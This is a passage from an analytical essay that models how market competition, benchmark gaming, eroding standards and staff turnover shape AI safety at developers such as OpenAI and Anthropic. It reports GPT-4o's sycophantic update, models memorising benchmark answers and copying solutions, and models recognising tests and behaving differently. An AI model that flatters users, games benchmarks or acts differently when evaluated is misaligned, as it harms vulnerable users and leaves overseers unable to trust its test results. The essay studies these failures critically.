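In a third case, which Sytsma calls a "stable gap", the outcome depends on how scarce hardware is. With plentiful hardware, the lead would grow, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 exceeds 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. With scarce hardware, it slowly shrinks, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 is less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. A shortage of chips or power can therefore hold the leader back. But if the leader reinvests enough of its income, the shortage protects it instead, because the follower can't afford to catch up. A shorter account of the work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, explains that this can happen even if the technology spreads relatively freely.

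### How often the lead became dominance

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader began with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Each of the eight combinations had 500 runs, and each run covered 20 years.

The lead faded in 21 percent of the runs. In 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, Sytsma's threshold for extreme dominance. In the remaining 28 percent, the lead was growing but had not reached that threshold, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher than the follower's. A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but had almost no effect on how often the lead faded. With fast investment, for example, the share of runs ending in extreme dominance rose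 from 46 percent for a three-month head start to 62 percent for a two-year one.

Of the 2,024 runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96 percent) included a self-reinforcing technology lead, which might arise if AI speeds up AI research. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the others, and the feedback loop between learning and deployment drove only 2. That loop is rarely the driver, partly because growing deployment soon runs into hardware limits, after which reinvestment becomes the driver.

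These shares depend heavily on the ranges. The technology gap's own rate of change could be anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, and any positive value makes the lead grow in this model, so the lead was certain to grow in about five-eighths of the runs. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, more than 40 percent also had a growing lead, but only about one in twenty reached a hundredfold gap. The shorter account reports that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions". The runs support this for a lead that keeps growing, but much less for one that becomes overwhelming within 20 years.

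### Acting early and acting forcefully

Sytsma then reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower act once the leader's income was five times its own. One strategy, full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its infrastructure construction. The other, ecosystem containment, uses technical standards and purchasing rules to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's systems. The table gives the percentage of these runs in which the follower avoided a hundredfold gap.

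| Cause of the growing lead | Strategy | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology lead feeds on itself | Denial | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Technology lead feeds on itself | Containment | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Hardware reinvestment or flywheel | Denial | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Hardware reinvestment or flywheel | Containment | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Denial works well against reinvestment because it weakens several links of that loop at once. Against a self-reinforcing technology lead, it mostly causes a short delay. Even the strong version delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of only 1.3 years in the runs where it failed to prevent it.

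Strong denial works more often when the follower acts sooner. In cases where technology feeds on itself, it prevents a hundredfold gap about 25 percent of the time if the follower acts while the gap is still small, compared with 11.5 percent if the follower acts at a fivefold gap. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because a fivefold gap is already closer to a hundredfold one. The natural logarithm of the gap is 1.6 at fivefold and 4.6 at a hundredfold, so after the follower acts at a fivefold gap, the logarithm needs to grow only by a factor of about 2.9.

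Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, whatever causes the lead. The results support this less clearly when the lead comes from reinvestment or the flywheel. In those cases, strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points, and switching from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap triples the success rate. These success rates also come from only about 80 runs.

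### From an economic lead to a risky release

Sytsma assumes that AI systems can be deployed reliably. The model leaves out alignment failures, misuse and loss of control, and has no variable for testing time. Nobody therefore deploys a dangerous system in the runs where the leader becomes dominant, and the interventions protect the follower's income rather than public safety. Denial could even make deployment riskier, because it brings the competitors closer together and so may intensify the race.

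A compounding loop gives the leader a reason to hurry. If a lead grows at a rate of 0.7 a year, starting a month late leaves it about 6 percent smaller at every later date. In the scaling-wall case, the loss from waiting a month shrinks over time. A developer that believes its lead will compound will therefore expect to lose more from extra testing than one that expects progress to stall, even if both sell the same product.

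But a growing lead also lets a company be more careful. Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model lapses if the company loses its lead, so the promise would stay in force longer as the lead grows. The RAND model cannot show which effect is stronger.

The evidence that money shortens testing is mostly testimony from people in and around the industry. Insiders told Mills that the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety, and critics argued that trillions of dollars in incentives will always outweigh plans to slow down. Others disagreed, including Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, who thinks people can work out how to scale the models safely. A better study would compare developers' testing times before and after they took on large commitments, allowing for what rivals released in the meantime.

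### What weakens the loop

Imitation and falling prices reduce what a company earns from a given lead. Mills reported that developers have to keep customers from moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often more cheaply. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut prices. If prices halve, it must sell twice as much to earn the same revenue, and the loop through which revenue buys computing power weakens. But its financial commitments stay the same, so lower prices can slow the growth of capability while making the next release more urgent.

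Longer contracts could relieve some of that urgency. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower rates if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend that they can't cancel. Kahn presents this as a way to protect the company's finances, but it could also help safety, because the company has more time to test if customers can't leave right away.

Shortages of chips and electricity slow the loop by lengthening the delay between spending money and getting computing capacity. In 2023, according to McKinsey, only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could package Nvidia's H100 chips with memory at the scale AI companies wanted, and buyers reportedly waited up to 11 months for servers. TSMC expanded faster than it ever had, but electricity was also a bottleneck. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents these obstacles as adjustment costs, which make it more expensive to add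 capacity quickly. But buyers who expect a shortage may order earlier and commit to buying more, which increases their later bills.

A well-funded competitor can spend its way closer to the leader, and Google plans to raise $80 billion for AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The plan also shows how much the loop depends on investors' confidence. If they lose it, the loop runs in reverse. Companies have less money for computing power, their next models improve less, and investors grow more doubtful. This would slow development in the long run, but in the short run a company with doubtful investors and large bills has a strong reason to release something impressive. Investors showed little doubt about Anthropic in November, when they paid more than its proposed price in a falling market.

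Developers themselves could also weaken the loop's link between computing power and capability. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that companies should avoid using their computing power to improve models. They could still use it to serve customers, but that is by far the smaller part of Anthropic's computing bill. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not pace its development unless the whole industry does.

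Finally, a disaster would be bad for business. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe what could harm the company. In them, the company admits that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "are incomplete". Because customers can leave at short notice, a serious accident could cut revenue as quickly as a disappointing model would, and the company would still have to pay its computing bills. The commitments that make delay expensive therefore also give executives a financial reason to avoid recklessness, at least if they expect customers to notice an accident and blame the company.

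This deterrent covers only the harm that comes back to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Investors also can't lose more than they put in. If a company is worth $1.5 trillion, an accident that causes $10 trillion of damage costs its shareholders no more than one that causes $2 trillion, so the financial incentive to prevent accidents stops growing once the damage exceeds the company's value.

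## How benchmark scores and usage figures displace safety goals

Customers and investors can reward a developer only for what they can see, and scores are the easiest thing to see. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems for AI models, lets anyone compare two coding models at a glance. Few buyers could find such a number for how often each model would feed a lonely user's delusions. A developer that wants money and recruits therefore has good reason to work on the benchmark:

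effort spent on raising the score → (+) score → (+) customers, investment and recruits → (+) effort spent on raising the score

This reinforcing loop takes time and computing power away from aims that are harder to measure. It also makes the score less informative, because a model tuned for a test may do better on the test than on the work the test is meant to represent. Eventually people notice and stop trusting the score. This balancing loop is slow, and people usually just switch to another score.

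The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes this along with the more familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's law covers three different problems. A measure can drift from its aim, for example when a benchmark's answers leak into training data. A developer can game the measure by submitting many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. A company can also lower the standard by deciding that whatever level of safety it has reached is the level it needs. Better measurement can correct drift and make gaming harder, but it can't stop anyone from lowering the standard.

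### Publishing the best of many scores

On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength π and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

π(i) / (π(i) + π(j)).

The scores are a logarithmic version of these strengths. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51 percent of the time.

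Singh and colleagues audited about 2 million votes and 243 models and found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Picking the best result inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If luck has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 equally good versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points.

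Singh and colleagues tested this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the site, replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the margins of error overlap. That is right, but noise raises the score of a developer that can enter many times and keep its best result.

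Arena's better argument is that the gain from luck disappears as new users vote. By its estimate, 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes and eventually nothing. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports much larger gains from a simulation, but its figures are inconsistent (about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage, about 50 from 20 in another), and Arena points out that they depend on a spread the researchers chose. Arena's own estimate is probably closer to the truth for luck alone, though even 11 points can change a ranking in which four models are within 17 points of each other.

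Versions of a model also differ in quality, and Arena thinks it is good if private tests help developers find the best one, which here means the one voters like most. To examine how much this matters, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, each with a different share of Arena data. They compared each version's answers with those of a Meta model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

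| Arena data in training (%) | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The model's win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while its MMLU score fell slightly. Arena objected that an AI model, rather than people, judged the ArenaHard answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it can't show whether the model became more useful in conversation. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can quickly raise its score on a test similar to the leaderboard without making its model better in general.

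Both sides have interests at stake. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Arena sells evaluations to developers such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that annualized revenue from Arena's paid service had more than tripled from $30 million since December. Arena therefore probably earns more when developers care more about scores.

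The criticism had some effect. Under the April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers may still test several versions in private, but a model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its release. This reduces the benefit of luck but does nothing to stop developers from tuning models to please voters.

### Benchmarks that wear out

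A benchmark can gradually stop measuring what it was meant to measure, even if nobody cheats. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model has to change the code to pass tests it can't see. Developers soon began reporting their models' scores with each major release.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised developers to stop reporting scores on the test. The company had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of its earlier models often failed them, and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. If the other problems were sound, a model that hadn't been trained on the answers could hardly score above 84 percent, and the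 best score had already reached 80.9. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions, which showed that its training data had included them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. By then, a higher score may have shown only that a model had memorized more of the benchmark.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice less than five months later, on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. If models had failed all the broken tasks, no score could have exceeded about 70 percent. Some tests were lax enough to pass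 an incomplete fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing evidence against its own models' scores, though it gave up little by abandoning a test on which progress had slowed. The errors matter for safety because OpenAI uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less capable and could hide a dangerous level of skill.

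### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Usage figures can displace safety goals in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company came to release a sycophantic model update, one that tended to please users at the expense of truth or their own good. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that do well on several signals, and for this update it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Before the launch, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update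 seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so they had no number to set against the favorable ones. The company launched the update and later admitted this was the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said people who tried one version of ChatGPT were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI had begun tracking return rates in early 2023, over some researchers' objections, and by April 2025 they were an important yardstick.

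OpenAI said its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, OpenAI had the warning and gave it less weight than the user metrics. Sycophancy could also be measured, since Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was in use for only a few days, so most of these cases probably involved other versions. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

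User ratings strongly influenced OpenAI's engineers. In a Wall Street Journal passage that the blogger ziyunli quotes in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, people involved in training GPT-4o recalled that early versions that relied heavily on users' preferences hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users loved the model, and engineers kept using these signals even though some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

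Making ChatGPT's model more intelligent had become a less reliable way to increase usage. *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT* (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Efrati) reports that, according to one employee, usage used to surge after every big upgrade, and that some staff noticed users no longer responded in the same way. This gives a company that aims for usage more reason to work on the chatbot's personality.

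### Standards that fall to meet performance

When a company falls short of its own safety standard, it can close the gap by improving or by asking less of itself. Each response forms a balancing loop:

gap → (+) safety work → (+) safety performance → (−) gap

gap → (+) pressure to relax the standard → (−) standard → (+) gap

System dynamics modelers call this structure "eroding goals". Its two loops combine into a reinforcing loop in which a lower standard leads the company to do less safety work, its safety performance drops, and an even lower standard then seems reasonable.

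Let S be the standard and P the performance. Suppose the company makes up its shortfall at a rate r and relaxes its standard at a rate e, while outside pressure reduces performance by p a year:

dP/dt = r × (S − P) − p

dS/dt = −e × (S − P)

The gap settles at p / (r + e). The standard then stays constant if e is zero, but if e is above zero, the standard and performance both keep falling by e × p / (r + e) a year.

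For example, a company wants tests for 90 percent of the known ways its chatbot can harm users and has them for 80 percent. Newly discovered kinds of harm would reduce this coverage by 10 points a year if nobody wrote more tests. With r at 0.5 and a fixed standard, the gap grows to 20 points and coverage levels off at 70 percent. If e is also 0.5, the gap stays at 10 points, but the standard falls by 5 points a year. After six years the company aims for 60 percent and achieves 50. A board that saw only the gap would think the company was doing better with the falling standard than with the fixed one.

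OpenAI's conduct after April 2025 partly fits this pattern. It rolled GPT-4o back to the March version, which Altman had also called too sycophantic, because an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. In August it released GPT-5, which flattered users less and which some users found cold. By mid-October, Altman had announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. The same month, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A memo set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year.

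The pressure grew in December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" two weeks after Google released a stronger model. He moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other projects, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he also wanted to make "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped cause the trouble in April.

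But OpenAI did take steps to maintain its safety standard. Fortune (2026) reported that the company would retire GPT-4o that February despite protests from devoted users, perhaps 100,000 of whom still used the model every day. Its successor, GPT-5.2, had extra guardrails against the kind of attachment these users had formed. By late 2025 OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, which may have helped to maintain the standard.

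Anthropic's narrower promise to delay dangerous models is a clearer example of a lower standard. But that promise depends on the company's lead over competitors, so e in these equations would have to vary with what rivals do.

### Tests that fall behind the danger

Tests for dangerous capabilities check whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or deceive the people overseeing it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, modeled how such tests can fail. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and assume that tests never raise false alarms, so testers can only underestimate the danger. Each part of the scale has a detection rate, k. If a model has gone a distance d past a danger threshold, the chance that the tests have missed this is

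e^(−k × d).

Suppose the threshold is 5 and models eventually reach 10. With a constant detection rate of 0.5, the chance of never noticing is e^(−2.5), or about 8 percent. If danger rises by one unit per period, testers who do notice are about 1.5 periods late on average. A detection rate of 2 reduces that average delay to half a period.

Suppose nobody has funded tests of the most severe dangers, and the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of a miss rises to e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41 percent, for the weaker set of tests. It is still only 9 percent for the stronger set, because that set tests well just past the threshold. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

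Bova and colleagues then simulated how market pressure could affect a set of tests over several years. The developer invests heavily in new tests at first, then cuts back sharply as its models improve and the reward for releasing them first grows. In system dynamics terms, the tests are a stock that the developer has stopped replenishing. For a while, the existing tests still cover the models, and estimates of danger even become more accurate. Confidence in the tests is highest shortly before the models outgrow them. The estimates then fall far behind just after the models cross the threshold, and testers will probably never detect the crossing.

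The simulation assumes that developers cut investment and shows what would happen as a result. Bova and colleagues base that assumption on models of AI races and on what they call tentative evidence, such as the short time that leading developers give outside evaluators. The assumption is plausible, given that rivalry also shortens testing periods. But the detection rates are invented, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the rates of real tests are hard to estimate.

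Real tests may be worse than the model implies, because recent AI models often recognize that they are being tested and may behave differently.

### When measurement restrains developers

GPT-4o's flattery reached the public partly because OpenAI had not measured it, so the problems with metrics are not a reason for developers to measure less. Afterward, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over problems such as deception, even if users like the model. In October 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists also compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems.

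A parent or school can use a comparison like this to choose a chatbot, and a regulator can write a minimum score into a rule. That creates a balancing loop:

harmful behavior → (+) bad test results → (+) pressure from buyers and regulators → (+) safety effort → (−) harmful behavior

There is good reason to expect such a loop, but OpenAI's case is weak evidence for it. Public complaints and news reports came before most of the new tests, so the pressure may have led to the tests rather than resulted from them. The audit of Chatbot Arena is a better example of outside measurement changing behavior, although it changed a leaderboard's rules rather than a developer's.

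Safety scores are also subject to Goodhart's law. Bova and colleagues warn that developers who compete to look safe may prefer tests for risks that shrink anyway as models become more capable. This is harder to do if outsiders choose the tests, keep writing new ones and publish every result. Outsiders also have to set the passing score, or developers can lower it when a model falls short.

### What a modeler could track

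To detect drift, a modeler could compare an AI model's score on a public benchmark with its score on new, private problems of the same difficulty. If the gap grows, the public score is becoming a worse measure of ability. A model of the feedback loop should treat score and ability as separate quantities, since one can hold steady while the other falls, just as catch per unit of effort sometimes holds steady while a fishery shrinks. It is also easy to record how long benchmarks last. OpenAI relied on SWE-bench Verified for 18 months and recommended its replacement for less than five months.

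Two useful measures of leaderboard gaming are the number of private versions a developer tests for each one it releases and how far the released version's score falls once new votes come in. Arena has the data for both.

Developers publish new versions of their safety frameworks, so the public can see when they lower their standards. A modeler could date each change to a threshold and check how close the company's models were to crossing it at the time. If companies usually relax thresholds that a model is about to cross, the rate e is above zero, and the dates give a rough estimate of its size.

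Tests for dangerous capabilities are harder to follow from outside the companies. A modeler would want to know what share of its development budget a company spends on new tests, how long it uses a model before someone discovers a dangerous capability in it, and how often it launches a model over its testers' objections. The GPT-4o update was one such launch, but calculating a rate also requires counting the times a company held a model back after testers objected, and only the companies can supply that number.

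## How staff and AI research labor shift toward capability work

Testers can object to a launch only while they work for the company, and managers are more likely to listen to testers who know the model well. Skilled staff are a stock that hiring fills and departures drain, and training determines how much each person can do. Turnover lowers a team's skill even when headcount holds steady. If 30 people a year leave a team of 100 and 30 others replace them, about a quarter of the team is always in its first year.

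### Who joins and who leaves

The company with the best models can usually hire the best people, who then help it stay ahead:

quality of models → (+) prestige and pay → (+) skilled applicants → (+) quality of models

This reinforcing loop also works between teams inside one company. If staff who do capability work get more attention and promotions, ambitious recruits will ask to do it, and the safety teams will have fewer good candidates. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on a similar loop, in which a company attracts staff through a reputation for responsibility rather than by having the best models.

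Departures create a second loop. Staff who worry about safety find it easier to speak up when many colleagues agree with them. When some quit, dissent weakens, the rest see less point in staying, and more quit.

Suppose a company has 200 worried employees, hires 40 more each year and loses a fifth of the group each year, so the group's size is stable. Then 20 people resign at once over a bad decision. If the departure rate stays at a fifth, the group is back to about 195 after seven years. But suppose the rate rises by two percentage points for every ten people the group is below 200. The rate is then 24 percent at 180 people, so 43 leave in the first year and only 40 arrive. The group falls to 150 in about seven years and eventually settles near 100. Under the same rule, a group that started at 220 would grow.

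These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Resignations like Coxon's and Zarkesh's show that some people leave over safety, but not that worried staff leave faster than their colleagues, because people who move to a rival for more money rarely explain their reasons publicly. News reports of pay are also unrepresentative, because enormous offers make the news for being unusual. To measure the loop, a modeler would need yearly figures for headcount, hires, departures, pay and where departing staff went, for both safety and capability teams, all of which the companies have in their personnel records.

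The *Pacing the Frontier* statement has 1,386 signatures, a count of concern rather than departures. If the departure loop had already removed most concerned employees, few would have been left to sign, so the count suggests that it hasn't. Signing alongside a thousand others is also much easier than objecting alone in a meeting.

People who fear AI disagree about whether to work for the companies that build it. Those in favor argue that insiders can study models that outsiders never see, and that a company without worried staff would be worse. Those against argue that a respected recruit brings the company skill and a better reputation, and may gradually come to believe that the company has to win, as Zarkesh thinks colleagues at Anthropic did. Joining changes little if the person who would otherwise have taken the job would have been just as careful. The kind of work matters too, because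 getting a model to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product.

In the example above, five recruits would make a group of 198 start growing but wouldn't stop a group of 150 from shrinking. Resigning weakens dissent most when the group is close to the size at which it would start growing, though a public resignation may also inform people outside the company.

### The capability trap

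Staff who stay can also drift away from the work that keeps a company safe, without anyone deciding that they should. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explained how this happens in factories and engineering departments. They use "capability" to mean how much a process yields per hour of work, not how capable an AI model is. Time spent on maintenance, training and better methods builds this capability, while wear and outdated procedures erode it.

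People under pressure to produce more first work longer hours. When they run out of hours, they skip maintenance and training. Output rises immediately because they have more time for production and the process has not yet deteriorated. Later the process deteriorates, output falls, and the pressure to skip maintenance grows. Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, call this reinforcing loop the capability trap.

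Take a safety tester with a 40-hour week. Let C be the number of checks the tester completes per hour, W the weekly hours spent testing and I the weekly hours spent improving the tools:

dC/dt = 0.05 × I − 0.5 × C

checks per week = C × W

With 30 hours of testing and 10 of improvement, C stays at 1 and the tester completes 30 checks a week. The table shows what happens if the hours change.

| Hours testing / improving | Checks at once | After 1 year | After 2 years | Eventually |
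|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 10 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 36 / 4 | 36 | 27.5 | 22.3 | 14.4 |
| 24 / 16 | 24 | 29.7 | 33.1 | 38.4 |

For about eight months, the tester who neglects the tools does more checks than before. A manager who judges the change after one quarter will conclude that it worked. The tester who invests in the tools looks worse for a little over a year.

Managers also misread where the extra output comes from. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager pushes for six more productive hours per person per week. Workers find two by cutting breaks and the other four by cutting time for improvement and training. The manager sees only the six hours, overestimates the effect of the pressure threefold, and decides that people had been slacking. When output drops months later, the manager naturally pushes harder. Workers hide their shortcuts, which makes the mistake harder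 to discover. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". Companies then promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people in turn favor others like themselves.

The 2002 paper draws on 64 interviews about two programs at a division of an American carmaker. One cut the average time to manufacture a product from about 15 days to less than one day. The other, a new process for developing products, mostly failed because engineers had to learn it while meeting their usual deadlines. The same executive led both programs, so leadership is unlikely to explain why their results differed. Delay is a better explanation, since factory improvements can pay off within months, while improvements in product development take years.

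The researchers picked these programs because one was a striking success and the other was not. They built the theory from the interviews, so the interviews can't also be used to test it. They had seen similar behavior in over a dozen case studies, and *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and to American health care. That range is impressive, but it also suggests the theory is easy to fit to almost any failing organization.

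AI developers still have reason to worry about this trap. Repenning and Sterman observe that improvements wear out sooner where products and people change quickly, and a test built for one model may be of little use for the next. A developer that neglects its tests can also keep releasing models on schedule for years, whereas a factory that skips maintenance soon misses its production targets. To find out whether a developer is in the trap, one could record how its safety staff divide their time between checking the next release and building better checks.

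### A simulation of safety at NASA

NASA lost the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven on February 1, 2003. According to *Assessment and Plan for Organizational Culture Change at NASA*, the investigation board found that the agency's culture and history had contributed to the accident as much as any technical failure. NASA had strengthened its safety organization after losing the shuttle Challenger and its crew in 1986, but Leveson, Barrett and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* that these protections slowly wore away until similar pressures contributed to the loss of Columbia.

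The same group at MIT built a system dynamics model of this drift, probably the closest earlier use of the method to the problem of AI developers. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes a first version with only a few loops. Successful launches raise expectations, which increases the pressure to launch more often. Success also makes managers complacent, so they cut safety work. Accidents usually take years to follow, and in the meantime the cuts seem harmless. In the simulation, risk rises unnoticed until an accident makes safety a priority again, and then the cycle repeats. Dulac and colleagues concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a program appears to be doing very well.

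The nine connected parts of the full model cover risk, the launch rate, the aging of the shuttles, managers' view of the program's success, the resources for safety, the skills and number of safety staff, the quality of their work, how NASA learns from incidents, and the new Independent Technical Authority. NASA had set up the authority so that experts outside the normal chain of command would make the technical decisions that affect safety.

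Dulac and colleagues ran the model 200 times, varying the settings for the new authority by up to 30 percent in either direction. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although complacency gradually weakened it. In the rest, its influence rose quickly and then collapsed. Accidents followed, and managers gave safety more resources, but too late, because the authority had already lost its credibility. Staff overwhelmed with problems then issued large numbers of waivers, or permissions to fly without meeting a requirement.

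One finding was that hiring more contractors made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer oversee them, after which risk rose steeply. A growing number of waivers was a poor warning sign because it became noticeable only when risk was already rising. The number of incidents under investigation gave earlier warning. The authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers did too, because employees know which jobs carry prestige. An AI company could similarly record how many of its strongest researchers apply to join its safety teams and how many ask to leave them.

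The model also exposed a weakness in the authority's independence. The authority's senior experts had their own budget and managers, but they relied on information from engineers who also worked on the projects under review. Safety reviewers at an AI company would have the same problem if their evidence came from the team trying to launch the AI model.

The validation was thinner than these results might suggest. Dulac and colleagues checked that each part of the model behaved sensibly in isolation. For instance, the part that allocates resources should hold safety spending constant if nobody is under schedule or budget pressure. These tests show that the model works as its builders intended. They drew its structure from interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience with NASA, so it was bound to reproduce the story of Columbia to some extent. They did not show that it could predict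 incidents it had not been built to explain, and they wrote that the proposed warning signs still needed testing on the real system. The simulations ran for about 1,000 months, or 83 years, which is longer than NASA has existed, so the three-quarters figure is not an estimate of the authority's chances. The model is more useful for showing which warning signs might come early and which are likely to come late.

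### When AI does the research

AI systems now write code and run experiments at the companies that develop them, which creates a short reinforcing loop:

capability of models → (+) speed of research → (+) capability of models

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside measurement of this loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's models.

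METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure is 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

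METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. Lorica adds that METR is confident faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

METR's result also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors.) These low expectations make it less likely that METR's result was biased by what the team hoped or expected to find.

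We can't tell from one doubling of the pace of progress whether the pace will double again. If one unit is the progress that used to take a year, Anthropic completes two units a year at twice the old pace. If every two units doubled the pace, the next two would take a year, the two after that six months, and the two after that three months. Progress would become infinite after two years, though something would stop it first. If every two units raised the pace by only 10 percent, the second pair would take about eleven months. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

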